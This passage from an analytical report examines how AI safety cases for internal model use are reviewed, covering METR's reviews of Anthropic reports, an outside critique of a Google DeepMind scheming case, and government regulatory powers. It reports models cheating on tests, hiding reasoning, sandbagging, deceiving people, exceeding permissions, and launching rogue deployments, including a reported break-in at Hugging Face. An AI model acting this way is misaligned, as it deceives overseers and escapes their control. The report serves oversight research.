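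The training problem also seems to have continued after the correction. According to the post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the company mistakenly trained against the chain of thought (CoT) more than once. The post argues that such mistakes give a misleading picture of how well current models are aligned, and that future models could partly inherit the habit of hiding their reasoning. It also concedes that Anthropic doesn't currently rely much on the chain of thought in its risk report. METR could get a false statement corrected, but it couldn't make the company fix the cause of the mistake.

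### Claude Opus 4.6: the argument improves, the evidence doesn't

METR next reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the version Anthropic shared on 11 February, and an updated review covers a revision from 3 March. Anthropic again claimed that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR saw a draft of the internal review and the report's text without its five redactions, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed with the overall conclusion but had two major objections.

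One of METR's concerns was that Anthropic trusted its alignment assessment too much. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that Opus 4.6 could hide dangerous goals from the assessment, but METR described its own view of that claim as "uncertain". Models can probably tell that many of the test scenarios are artificial. The assessment had also missed some minor misbehavior, so it might have missed worse. In its own tests, for instance, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 had cheated, compared with five for the previous model, Opus 4.5, although it hadn't checked the two models in the same way.

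Anthropic also argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 that its alignment was unlikely to be dramatically different. METR, which had confidential information about the changes in training, thought they were plausibly too large for Opus 4.5's behavior to provide much assurance about Opus 4.6. This problem resembles the version mismatch in the coding-agent example, except that a reader of the public report couldn't have found it.

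METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model couldn't do. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR wanted specific, testable predictions about which long tasks the model would fail.

METR dropped or downgraded several issues after Anthropic gave it more information in confidential answers. Anthropic also disclosed in those answers that an experiment testing whether the model could complete a suspicious side task unnoticed had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's skill. This made METR slightly less worried about that skill, but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments had undetected problems.

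METR sent Anthropic a draft of its review on 25 February and received a revised report six days later. METR then removed two significant issues and six minor ones from its review, but kept both major objections. One of the significant issues it removed was that Anthropic had treated reinforcement learning as the main way a model could acquire dangerous goals, although other stages of training could plausibly produce them too. A company can revise an argument in six days, but new experiments to measure what a model can do, or how often it recognises that it is being tested, would probably take longer.

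METR (2026) published both reviews and recommended that people read the earlier one, because it assessed the report as METR first received it. This is good practice, because someone who read only the later review would get too favourable an impression of the report Anthropic had considered ready to send out.

### The survey of 16 employees

The survey mattered even more in the next document, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field, because the model couldn't yet replace even an entry-level researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the survey was the main evidence for this claim. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 participants believed the model met the threshold.

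Anthropic shared its survey questions and summaries of its later conversations with participants for METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so Anthropic could have reported the same result even if all 16 employees had put the chance at 45%.

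The answers weren't unanimous at first, either. Three people thought it likely that the model could do the job within that time, and two thought it already could. After Anthropic contacted these five, four put the chance below 50%. The fifth never answered directly, but Anthropic counted this person as a "no". METR had no reason to think the company had put strong pressure on anyone. Still, if a company follows up only with the people whose answers imply danger, any changed answers will be more reassuring.

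The survey's wording may also have influenced respondents. The title named the capability level that the survey would help rule in or out, and the key table contained questions about abilities that "we don't expect to see". METR doubted that employees could estimate such things accurately in any case, because software developers in its earlier trials had judged poorly how AI affected their work.

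Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument. Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation, but METR pointed out that AI progress could speed up dramatically without it. The risks could be much the same if models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, while people only chose the direction.

METR (2026) wrote that it would likely have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the report. It agreed because its own tests supported that conclusion and because no one had publicly reported the model automating any key field since its release. In the review of the sabotage report, METR would also have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

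A model that has never left the company has no public record, so anyone reviewing its internal use lacks the evidence that METR relied on in both 2026 reviews. METR wrote that without outside evidence it would likely have asked for much more information, and would have called some issues critical if the answers weren't good enough. A review of a new internal model ought to start from that stricter position.

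METR expected Anthropic to correct the miscounted answer, so it prepared an updated review with one significant and one minor issue removed. The other problems with the survey remained. The review came out in May and applied only to Opus 4.6 and less capable models. By then, some of Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for more than two months.

### Testing a published case from the outside

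Google DeepMind's safety case concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. The company argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm this way. It said a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and at least basic awareness of its own situation to do so, and that Gemini lacked at least one of these. The company based its claim about what a model would need on published literature and its own threat modelling, and its claim about what Gemini lacked on tests using proxy tasks.

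Barrett and colleagues reviewed this case part-time over three months, using Assurance 2.0, a framework from conventional safety engineering. Each reviewer first read the paper alone and listed concerns, which made the group less likely to settle on whatever the first speaker had noticed.

The reviewers first questioned the safety case's scope. Besides finding some terms unclear, as described earlier, they couldn't tell whether the case covered harm from honest mistakes, or from an employee misusing a model that was also scheming. They also wanted to know how long the case would stay valid. Situational awareness makes a model more useful, so developers are trying to increase it, which meant that Google DeepMind was in effect working to weaken its own safety case. The reviewers wanted the company to specify what behavior would show that the case no longer held.

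Next, the reviewers built their own system model, because the published paper didn't include one. A system model describes what the AI system consists of, where it runs and who oversees it. They then brainstormed routes to severe harm and worked out four in detail. Some of the routes they identified didn't require a scheming model, because ordinary unreliability could cause such harm if a company used a model in important systems.

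The reviewers also used a classification from car makers to help judge how demanding the review should be. It combines how bad the harm could be, how often the system is in a position to cause it, and how well people could control the situation. Here the harm could be severe, the model could have many chances to cause it if staff across Google used it, and people's control was uncertain. The reviewers therefore concluded that the safety case needed very strong evidence.

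Two reviewers looked for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail. Each examined every element of one branch of the argument, and then they criticised each other's work. They found undefined terms, steps that lacked justification, and doubts that Google DeepMind had raised itself but hadn't resolved. The company thought its case would hold in the near future despite those doubts, but it didn't estimate the remaining risk or explain why that risk was acceptable.

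The reviewers weighed each test result by comparing how likely it would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. Suppose a developer claims that a model isn't capable of stealth, and the model fails a stealth test. A model without stealth would fail nearly every time, say 95% of the time. But a stealthy model might fail on purpose, and if it did so 60% of the time, a failure would be only about 1.6 times as likely if the claim were true, which makes it weak evidence for the claim.

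These numbers are invented. Barrett and colleagues published none because the probabilities were too subjective and the tests overlapped. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini didn't robustly show top human-level stealth on the tasks Google DeepMind designed, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. The results for awareness followed the same pattern. The two reviewers who did this work found it a good discipline but said the outputs weren't directly useful.

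Finally, the team wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case fails to justify deployment. In one, the team argued that Google DeepMind's tests couldn't establish that an ability was absent, partly because the company hadn't shown that the model wasn't sandbagging. In another, it challenged the comparison between overseeing employees and overseeing AI, since AI systems work faster and many copies can fail in the same way. In the last, it argued that testing a product is never enough without evidence about how the company builds and manages it. Counter-cases seem a useful addition to a list of defeaters, because a developer can answer listed doubts one at a time without addressing their combined effect.

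### Does severe harm take a skilled deceiver?

The reviewers' most interesting finding is about Google DeepMind's premise that a misaligned model would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm. Google DeepMind based this premise on an analogy with employees. It argued that employees under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at hiding what they do, and that the same would be true of a model under similar oversight. If the premise is right, a model's poor score on stealth tests is very reassuring.

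Google DeepMind said that threat modelling and examples supported the claim about employees. Barrett and colleagues found only the assertion, in a short paragraph, that oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company. They then looked for cases of people causing great harm without hiding anything.

On 19 July 2024, a faulty configuration update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Estimated losses in the UK alone were at least $2 billion. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and lost more than $460 million. In both cases, someone had powerful access to live systems and the ordinary controls on that access failed, so causing the damage did not require stealth.

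Google DeepMind could reply that neither event was severe enough. Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so only the CrowdStrike outage counts as severe by their definition. Google DeepMind has elsewhere described severe harm as harm significant to humanity, and it could argue that a widespread computer outage falls short of that. Neither side can settle the point because the company didn't set a threshold in its safety case.

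It could also reply that both events were accidents, whereas its case was about deliberate harm, but this reply seems weaker. If a bad change can pass the usual checks by accident, someone could get a similar change through on purpose and might later claim it was a mistake. A model that planned only one such act wouldn't need to keep up a deception for long.

The examples show that a model that is bad at concealment isn't necessarily harmless, though they don't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could have caused a catastrophe. Its poor score on stealth tests therefore can't support the conclusion by itself. Google DeepMind would also have to show that the model has no access to such powerful routes, or that the controls on them would work. Similarly, the coding agent's reviewer should find out which live systems the agent can change, and who would have to approve a change, before being reassured by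 how rarely it misbehaves.

Some of the reviewers' other criticisms may be unfair to Google DeepMind, though the reviewers aren't at fault. They had very little contact with the company, which clarified the main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The company may have had a system model and a full hazard analysis that it never published. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the safety case had informed the decision to deploy Gemini or was only exploratory research, and they judged it by the standard for a real decision.

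Barrett and colleagues also set out to show that the system wasn't safe to deploy. That is a sensible way to counteract the authors' optimism, but it will find many faults in almost any case, so the severity of the faults matters more than their number. They praised the case as unusually explicit about its structure and possible defeaters. They don't report any change that Google DeepMind made in response to their review.

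Anyone with the published paper could have spotted the flaw in the premise about stealth, but outsiders would have needed Anthropic's help to discover the training pressure on Opus 4's reasoning or the employee who never answered the survey question. Outsiders can therefore test a case's logic without special access, but they can do much less to test whether its evidence is true.

### Examining the companies instead of their arguments

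All these reviewers started with a document that a developer had written. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR instead asked what AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could do if they turned against their developers. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited chains of thought, along with confidential information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR assessed the situation between 16 February and 16 March 2026.

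METR concentrated on what it calls a rogue deployment, a set of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence by means, motive and opportunity, the same headings that Delaney and colleagues use for safety arguments. It concluded that internal agents plausibly had all three for starting a small rogue deployment, but didn't have the means to make one highly robust, for instance by hiding a large one from an active investigation or keeping it running while the company seriously tried to shut it down.

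METR's evidence on means came from six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents could finish some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

To assess motive, METR relied on real incidents, including some that the companies had reported to it privately, and gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misalignment. Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or went beyond what they were allowed to do, to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. On opportunity, METR found that real monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behavior but varied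 in quality and had weaknesses.

METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months. Two months after METR published its report, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The break-in happened during a test, so it wasn't quite the situation METR had examined, but the models did go far beyond the limits of their task. METR's report had given readers good reason to worry about that kind of behavior.

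### What each approach can reveal

Reviewing an argument is the better way to hold a developer to its claims. METR could show that "none of the participants" was inaccurate because Anthropic had made that specific claim, which the company could then correct. But such a review tends to follow the topics chosen by the argument's author. An assessment of the whole company can examine uses that no safety case covers and models that the company never plans to release.

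METR thinks periodic assessments of companies are much more promising for addressing misalignment risks than the usual assessment of a single model at its public release. It was writing partly for its donors, so it had some reason to be enthusiastic about its own project. Its argument is a good one for internal use, because reviews on a fixed schedule would catch models that reviews tied to releases would miss. They would still miss problems that began and ended between two assessments, and the results would be somewhat out of date when they appeared, as they were in May.

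The *Frontier Risk Report* is also not enough to decide whether a company should let 3,000 employees use a particular coding agent. Someone still has to examine the specific model, its permissions and the argument for using it. METR gave each company a private report, but tried not to invite obvious public comparisons of the companies' safety or capabilities. Readers therefore learn that agents across the four companies plausibly could have started a small rogue deployment, but very little about which company has the weakest controls.

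METR's independence had limits in both kinds of work. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's two 2026 reviews. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, the companies had no right to approve the public text, but any of them could have withdrawn silently before agreeing to the release of its confidential information. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR says it stands by its conclusions, and they are critical enough to make this believable. Readers of a favourable conclusion would have more reason to ask what was missing.

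Reviewers also depend on the developer for facts they can't check. In its review of the pilot report, METR couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. The published reviews mostly show outsiders catching mistakes, and deliberate deception by a company would be harder to catch.

The choice of topics can also leave out something important. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, it didn't examine the sections on chemical and biological weapons. In August Anthropic disclosed a failure in that area. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the filters meant to stop models helping with biological weapons hadn't run on any traffic through the company's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people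 had access through those platforms. Anthropic hadn't mentioned the gap in February, presumably because it didn't know about it. A reviewer might have missed it too, but asking whether the filters covered all traffic could have prompted the company to check, as METR's question about training did.

Outside review also happens only if someone asks for it. In the August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an external review of the August report.

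## What can a government body do as a reviewer?

A government body can hold powers that no other reviewer has, though most government bodies that examine AI models today don't have them. The powers that matter for a safety case are to receive it, to demand the evidence behind it, to comment on it, and to forbid the use it is meant to justify.

An official who could only receive the safety case for the coding agent would read that the agent had passed its tests. If she could also demand evidence, she could compare the test logs with the deployment records and find the version mismatch. She could then comment on the mismatch, but the company might not listen. To take the agent away from 3,000 employees against the company's wishes, she would need the power to forbid its use.

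### What the UK institute has done

The British government set up its AI Security Institute in November 2023. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. But the institute can't compel a company to share a model, so it relies on developers' goodwill.

The AI Security Institute's work on safety cases has mostly been research. *Safety cases at AISI*, written in 2024, describes a plan to sketch cases for models more advanced than any that existed at the time. The institute would write some sketches itself, advise others who were writing them, and informally look for ways to break them. It had already begun working on sketches with two frontier developers and several research organisations.

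A safety case sketch is a best guess at how the argument for a particular safety method would go. It might rely on a test in which a team of attackers tries to defeat the controls around a model. The institute wanted such a sketch to specify where the model would run, what the controls were, and what limits the attackers worked under, such as whether they could keep trying until something succeeded. A reviewer needs to know these limits to judge how strongly the result supports the argument, because a monitor that withstands one attempt may still fail if attackers can make a thousand.

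This is good preparation for reviewing real cases, but there appears to be no public record of the institute reviewing a developer's full safety case for internal use, though it may have commented on one privately. Buhl and colleagues wrote in their post for the institute that safety cases were probably most useful for companies' own decisions, and that developers might share them with third parties in the future.

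The institute's model tests cover less than a review would. If its testers get the coding agent to break into a server, they have refuted any claim that it can't. If they fail, they still don't know how many employees use the agent, what permissions it has, or whether anyone reads the monitor's alerts.

The government wants the institute to do more, but still with companies' agreement. In October 2026 it promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. At the start of December, in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, which they can decline.

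A committee of MPs would go much further. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the MPs counted weak controls on internal deployment and the lack of a legal right to examine models among ten gaps in British safeguards. They want a new regulator, separate from the institute, that could require independent verification of safety claims, pause risky training and testing, and delay or prohibit deployment. Parliament would have to pass a law to carry out these recommendations.

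### Voluntary review in the United States

The institute's American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also tests models by agreement with their developers. It has no statute of its own, so an administration could close it or change its purpose fairly easily. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to establish the center in law (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)).

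The same month, President Trump signed an executive order that seeks early government access to advanced models. The order's framework is voluntary and focuses on cybersecurity and national security, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). The final version has about a month of access before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

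Giving government testers access a month before a model's publication can be too late for reviewing its internal use. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so testers with a month's access would have started around 7 March, 11 days after Anthropic's staff. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before release, so testers would have started about five months after OpenAI's staff. They might never have seen the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI didn't intend to release it.

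In September, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is also voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the controls work, an external auditor or evaluator checks them again, and an independent board committee receives the findings and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

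The Accord could improve reviews of internal use, because its first layer covers training and specifically includes stopping models from hacking other systems. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". The Accord gives no government body any of the four powers, and it establishes no government-appointed auditor or common method of testing.

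### What European law requires

The EU has the strongest powers now in force, though they are not well suited to internal use. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the whole European market or the general public. Developers can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice, which most of the large Western developers signed in 2025, though Meta refused.

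A developer that follows the Code sends a report on each such model to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The report is close to a safety case, since it must justify accepting the risks and describe conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, the Code also requires developers to plan for the risks of internal use and report on them.

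The timing is less helpful, because the report is generally due when the developer puts the model on the European market, and staff may have used the model for months by then. The Act also exempts research and development before that point. Its preamble excludes some purely internal uses but also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. A company and the Commission could reasonably disagree about whether the rules cover a coding agent for employees.

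The Commission has been able to enforce these obligations since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU, have it withdrawn or recalled, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But withdrawing a model from the market does little if the developer only uses it internally. The Commission might be able to require safeguards instead, but this would be harder to argue legally.

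### What the American states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with internal use more directly. A large developer must publish a framework that covers the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Under the framework, the developer must review whether its safeguards are adequate before using a model extensively inside the company. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

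A summary contains much less than a safety case, and SB 53 doesn't make the office responsible for deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The developer remains the main judge of whether its case is adequate. The state's attorney general can seek penalties for violations, and the November lawsuit against OpenAI shows that he can also ask a court for an injunction, but this is a slow way to stop an agent that employees are already using.

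Two other California bills concern reviewers. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors, with rules about their independence. Neither bill would have let an official halt internal use.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee it. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. These audits test compliance, so they could miss the version mismatch.

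CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus among such laws that companies should implement and publish safety frameworks. This makes it possible to hold a company to its promises, but does little if those promises are too weak.

### What the FRONTIER Act would change

The proposal closest to full government review is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. It would require large developers to hire a third party for an annual compliance audit and to send the Commerce Department a summary of their internal-use risks every three months. The Under Secretary for AI Security would have to review each summary.

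The largest developers would also need an adequacy assessment. This tier covers companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Independent verification organisations would do the assessments instead of the government, which would license each organisation after approving its methods and checking its independence from the industry.

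The bill explicitly includes internal use. The organisation would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to describe what it was doing about any recommendations, and the organisation would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether this was enough. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

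The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days. The Secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding. The company could seek a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

This power could stop a model, but it reverses the burden of proof in a safety case. Under the bill, the developer may carry on unless the government shows that catastrophe is imminent. The version mismatch alone wouldn't show that. An assessor could recommend new tests, and the company would have to respond, but it might not have to run them unless later regulations made such corrections compulsory.

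The bill also sets an unusual standard for adequate risk reduction, which a developer meets if a model's expected benefits outweigh its remaining catastrophic risk. A very useful model could therefore pass despite posing a large risk, even if the company got most of the benefit and outsiders bore most of the risk. The bill would at least make Congress responsible for the standard, whereas today each developer chooses its own.

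The Act isn't law, and its final form is uncertain. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill, perhaps without Obernolte, to override only weaker state laws. She published a summary of the new version on 19 November, but the text was still unpublished a week later. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, it will have to be reintroduced, though Democrats will then control both chambers.

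A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, shows how easily a law can miss internal use. Two members of Congress introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The breach began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill would probably not have applied to it.

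| Body | Receive a case | Demand evidence | Comment | Forbid internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | If the developer agrees | No | Yes | No |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | If the developer agrees | No | Yes | No |
| EU AI Office | Yes, but usually only by the time of market release | Yes, since August 2026 | Yes | Unclear; the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model from the market |
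| US states | California receives summaries of internal-use risk | Mainly through investigations and lawsuits | Yes, but with no duty to judge a case | Only through a court |
| US Commerce Department, under the July FRONTIER Act (not law) | Summaries and outside assessments | Yes | Yes, and it could order a new assessment | Yes, if a catastrophic risk is imminent |

### How a nuclear regulator accepts a case

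Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation holds all four powers and uses them together. The process for a major step, such as restarting a reactor after a serious fault, goes roughly like this:

1. The operator writes a safety case. Its site licence obliges it to do so, and to get permission before it takes certain steps.
2. Employees who didn't write the case check it, and the operator's nuclear safety committee considers it.
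3. The regulator's specialists examine a sample of the case, concentrating on the claims that matter most. They can ask for more evidence, commission their own analysis and inspect the plant.
4. They judge whether the operator has reduced the risk as low as is reasonably practicable. The operator must add a further safeguard unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.
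5. The regulator grants permission, grants it with limits, or withholds it.
6. Inspectors then check that the plant stays within the case. The regulator can order a shutdown, and a significant change needs a new case and sometimes a new permission.

In March 2018, the energy company EDF shut down a reactor at Hunterston B in Scotland for an inspection, which found more cracks in the graphite core than the existing safety case allowed. EDF had to show, among other things, that the control rods would still enter the cracked core during a severe earthquake. The regulator let the reactor restart in August 2020, but only for about six months of operation.

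The reactor stayed off because EDF no longer had an adequate argument for running it, and nobody had to prove that it was about to cause a disaster. Under the same rule, the coding agent would stop as soon as someone noticed the version mismatch, and start again when the developer had repaired the safety case.

AI developers could fairly object that a review on this timescale would take longer than the model stays in use. Nuclear engineers also have established ways to calculate how a core behaves in an earthquake, whereas nobody can yet calculate how often a model will misbehave. This second difficulty is more serious, because a regulator might have to refuse every high-capability model if it insisted on the nuclear standard of proof, and relaxing that standard would mean knowingly accepting incomplete arguments.

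The problem of speed is easier to reduce. A nuclear operator classifies changes to its plant by how much they could affect safety, and the regulator concentrates on the most significant. An AI regulator could approve a defined kind of internal use, with limits on permissions and capability, and let the developer change models within those limits. It would also need to check samples of the smaller changes, because the developer could otherwise classify a significant change as minor to avoid review.

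### When the regulator delegates: the Boeing 737 MAX

A regulator can have all the powers it needs and still miss a danger if it relies on the company to do the review work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets approved employees of aircraft manufacturers carry out certification tasks on its behalf. It used this system to certify the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

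In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. Boeing had made the software considerably more powerful during development. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing hadn't sent the FAA certification documents detailing this change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew of it, but key certification engineers said they didn't.

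This is another version mismatch. Important parts of the FAA understood an earlier, weaker version of the system Boeing was building. The FAA could have refused to certify the aircraft, but the people who might have objected didn't know the system had become more powerful.

The employees acting for the FAA were also in a difficult position, because Boeing still paid them and managed their careers. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, which congressional investigators later made public, 39% of respondents perceived potential undue pressure. Congress tightened the system in December 2020, partly by giving the FAA more control over who could do this work and by prohibiting interference with those who did it.

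Some delegation is probably unavoidable for AI. A government body with a small technical staff can't rerun every test at every developer, and the developer's employees understand the systems better. But the regulator should at least decide for itself which changes matter and who examines the system as a whole. The FRONTIER Act would delegate to licensed outside organisations, so a company's employees wouldn't be acting for the state. These organisations would still have to learn of a change before they could assess it.

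### Resident inspectors

A government body could learn of changes sooner by putting officials inside the company. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, where they can walk around, read records and talk to workers every day. If staff at an AI developer moved to a new version of the coding agent, a resident inspector could notice weeks before anyone updated the safety case.

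Inspectors who spend years among the same people may start to see problems as the company sees them. This is a form of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. To reduce this risk, the commission generally limits resident inspectors to seven years at one site. But when inspectors leave, their successors have to rebuild their knowledge of the plant. This problem might be worse for AI, since few people could do the job and each company's internal tools are different.

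Rotation also can't prevent capture higher up. In 2001 the commission wanted certain reactors inspected for cracks by the end of the year. The owner of Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, asked for more time. The commission had inspectors at the plant and the power to close it, and its staff had drafted a shutdown order. The staff still agreed to let the plant run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten a deep hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. The commission's inspector general concluded that the staff had agreed to the delay largely to limit the owner's financial losses.

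### The case for and against a government reviewer

The best argument for a government reviewer is that the law can compel a company to cooperate, whereas every other reviewer depends in some way on the company's consent. METR can publish criticism only if a developer gives it access, and management can dissolve an internal safety team that objects. A reviewer most needs test logs when they are embarrassing to the company, and a law can require the company to hand them over even then.

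Officials with security clearances can also use information that private evaluators can't, including some evidence about biological and nuclear weapons and about what foreign intelligence services can do. Knowing what a foreign service can do helps them judge whether the coding agent's controls would withstand it. Companies may also be more willing to show their security weaknesses to officials who face prison for leaking them.

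Someone must also decide whether to accept the residual risk. The British MPs think that ministers, who answer to Parliament, must decide what risks society should accept, while the AI Security Institute supplies technical evidence and a regulator enforces the decision. This seems right in principle, because the people whose servers the coding agent might attack can vote in elections but have no vote at the company.

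Governments hire slowly and usually pay less than AI companies do. They also face political pressure, which can weaken a review before it begins, as the cut from 90 days of access to a month suggests. In February 2026 the White House told a Utah senator that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill that would have required safety plans and incident reports from large developers. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it did not pass the Senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). A December 2025 presidential order had already directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)).

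The FRONTIER Act would be exposed to this kind of pressure. The Secretary of Commerce, a political appointee, would have the final say on emergency orders and wouldn't need the Under Secretary's agreement. The Secretary could therefore act quickly when experts were divided, but could also ignore a clear technical warning.

Governments also want economic growth from the companies they would review. The British statement announcing new funding for AI safety presented resilience to threats as a condition for gaining AI's economic benefits. Growth and safety often go together, since a disaster would hurt the industry, but they conflict when a review would delay a profitable model and the danger is uncertain.

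When the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people, Britain's Department of Energy was responsible for both promoting North Sea oil production and overseeing its safety. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended moving safety to a different regulator and requiring operators to submit safety cases to it. The government accepted both recommendations. If safety regulation should be separate from promotion, the U.S. Commerce Department is a questionable place for an AI regulator, because its mission includes promoting American business.

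A separate regulator would still belong to a state that wants capable models for itself. The June executive order combines early access to new models with plans to use AI in the government's own cyber defence, so the government may review a model that it is also eager to use. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity. If the developer of the coding agent also supplied it to a military agency, officials might be reluctant to find it too dangerous for the developer's own staff.

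These conflicts weaken the claim that a government reviewer would be neutral, but they don't make a company more entitled to accept risks on the public's behalf. They also support the MPs' proposal to separate the regulator from the institute and ministers. Voters could then blame ministers for setting the risk limit too high, and the regulator for failing to enforce it.

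## What expertise does a review need, and how much of it exists?

People who test AI models or study AI safety have done most of the reviews so far. But a safety case for internal use also makes claims about computer security, how employees behave and whether one claim follows from another, and few people can judge all of these.

The coding-agent case relies on test results, so the review needs someone with experience of model evaluation. Assessing the claim that the agent is rarely inclined to do harm requires expertise in alignment research, the study of whether models pursue the goals their developers intend. A computer security specialist has to judge whether the monitor and permissions would stop an agent that tried to get past them. Someone trained in safety argument has to check whether the evidence as a whole supports the conclusion. Someone also has to find out whether staff use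 the agent as the case describes, which is closer to the work of an auditor or accident investigator than to machine learning.

The table gives a rough judgement of who usually has each skill. Particular companies and agencies will differ.

| Skill | Question it helps to answer | Developer's safety staff | Board | Independent experts | Government bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | Did the tests measure what the author says? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, in testing institutes |
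| Alignment research | Would the agent behave as well in real work as in tests? | Yes | No | Some | A few |
| Computer security | Would the permissions and the monitor hold? | Yes, though often in another team | Occasionally one director | Some | Yes, especially in intelligence agencies |
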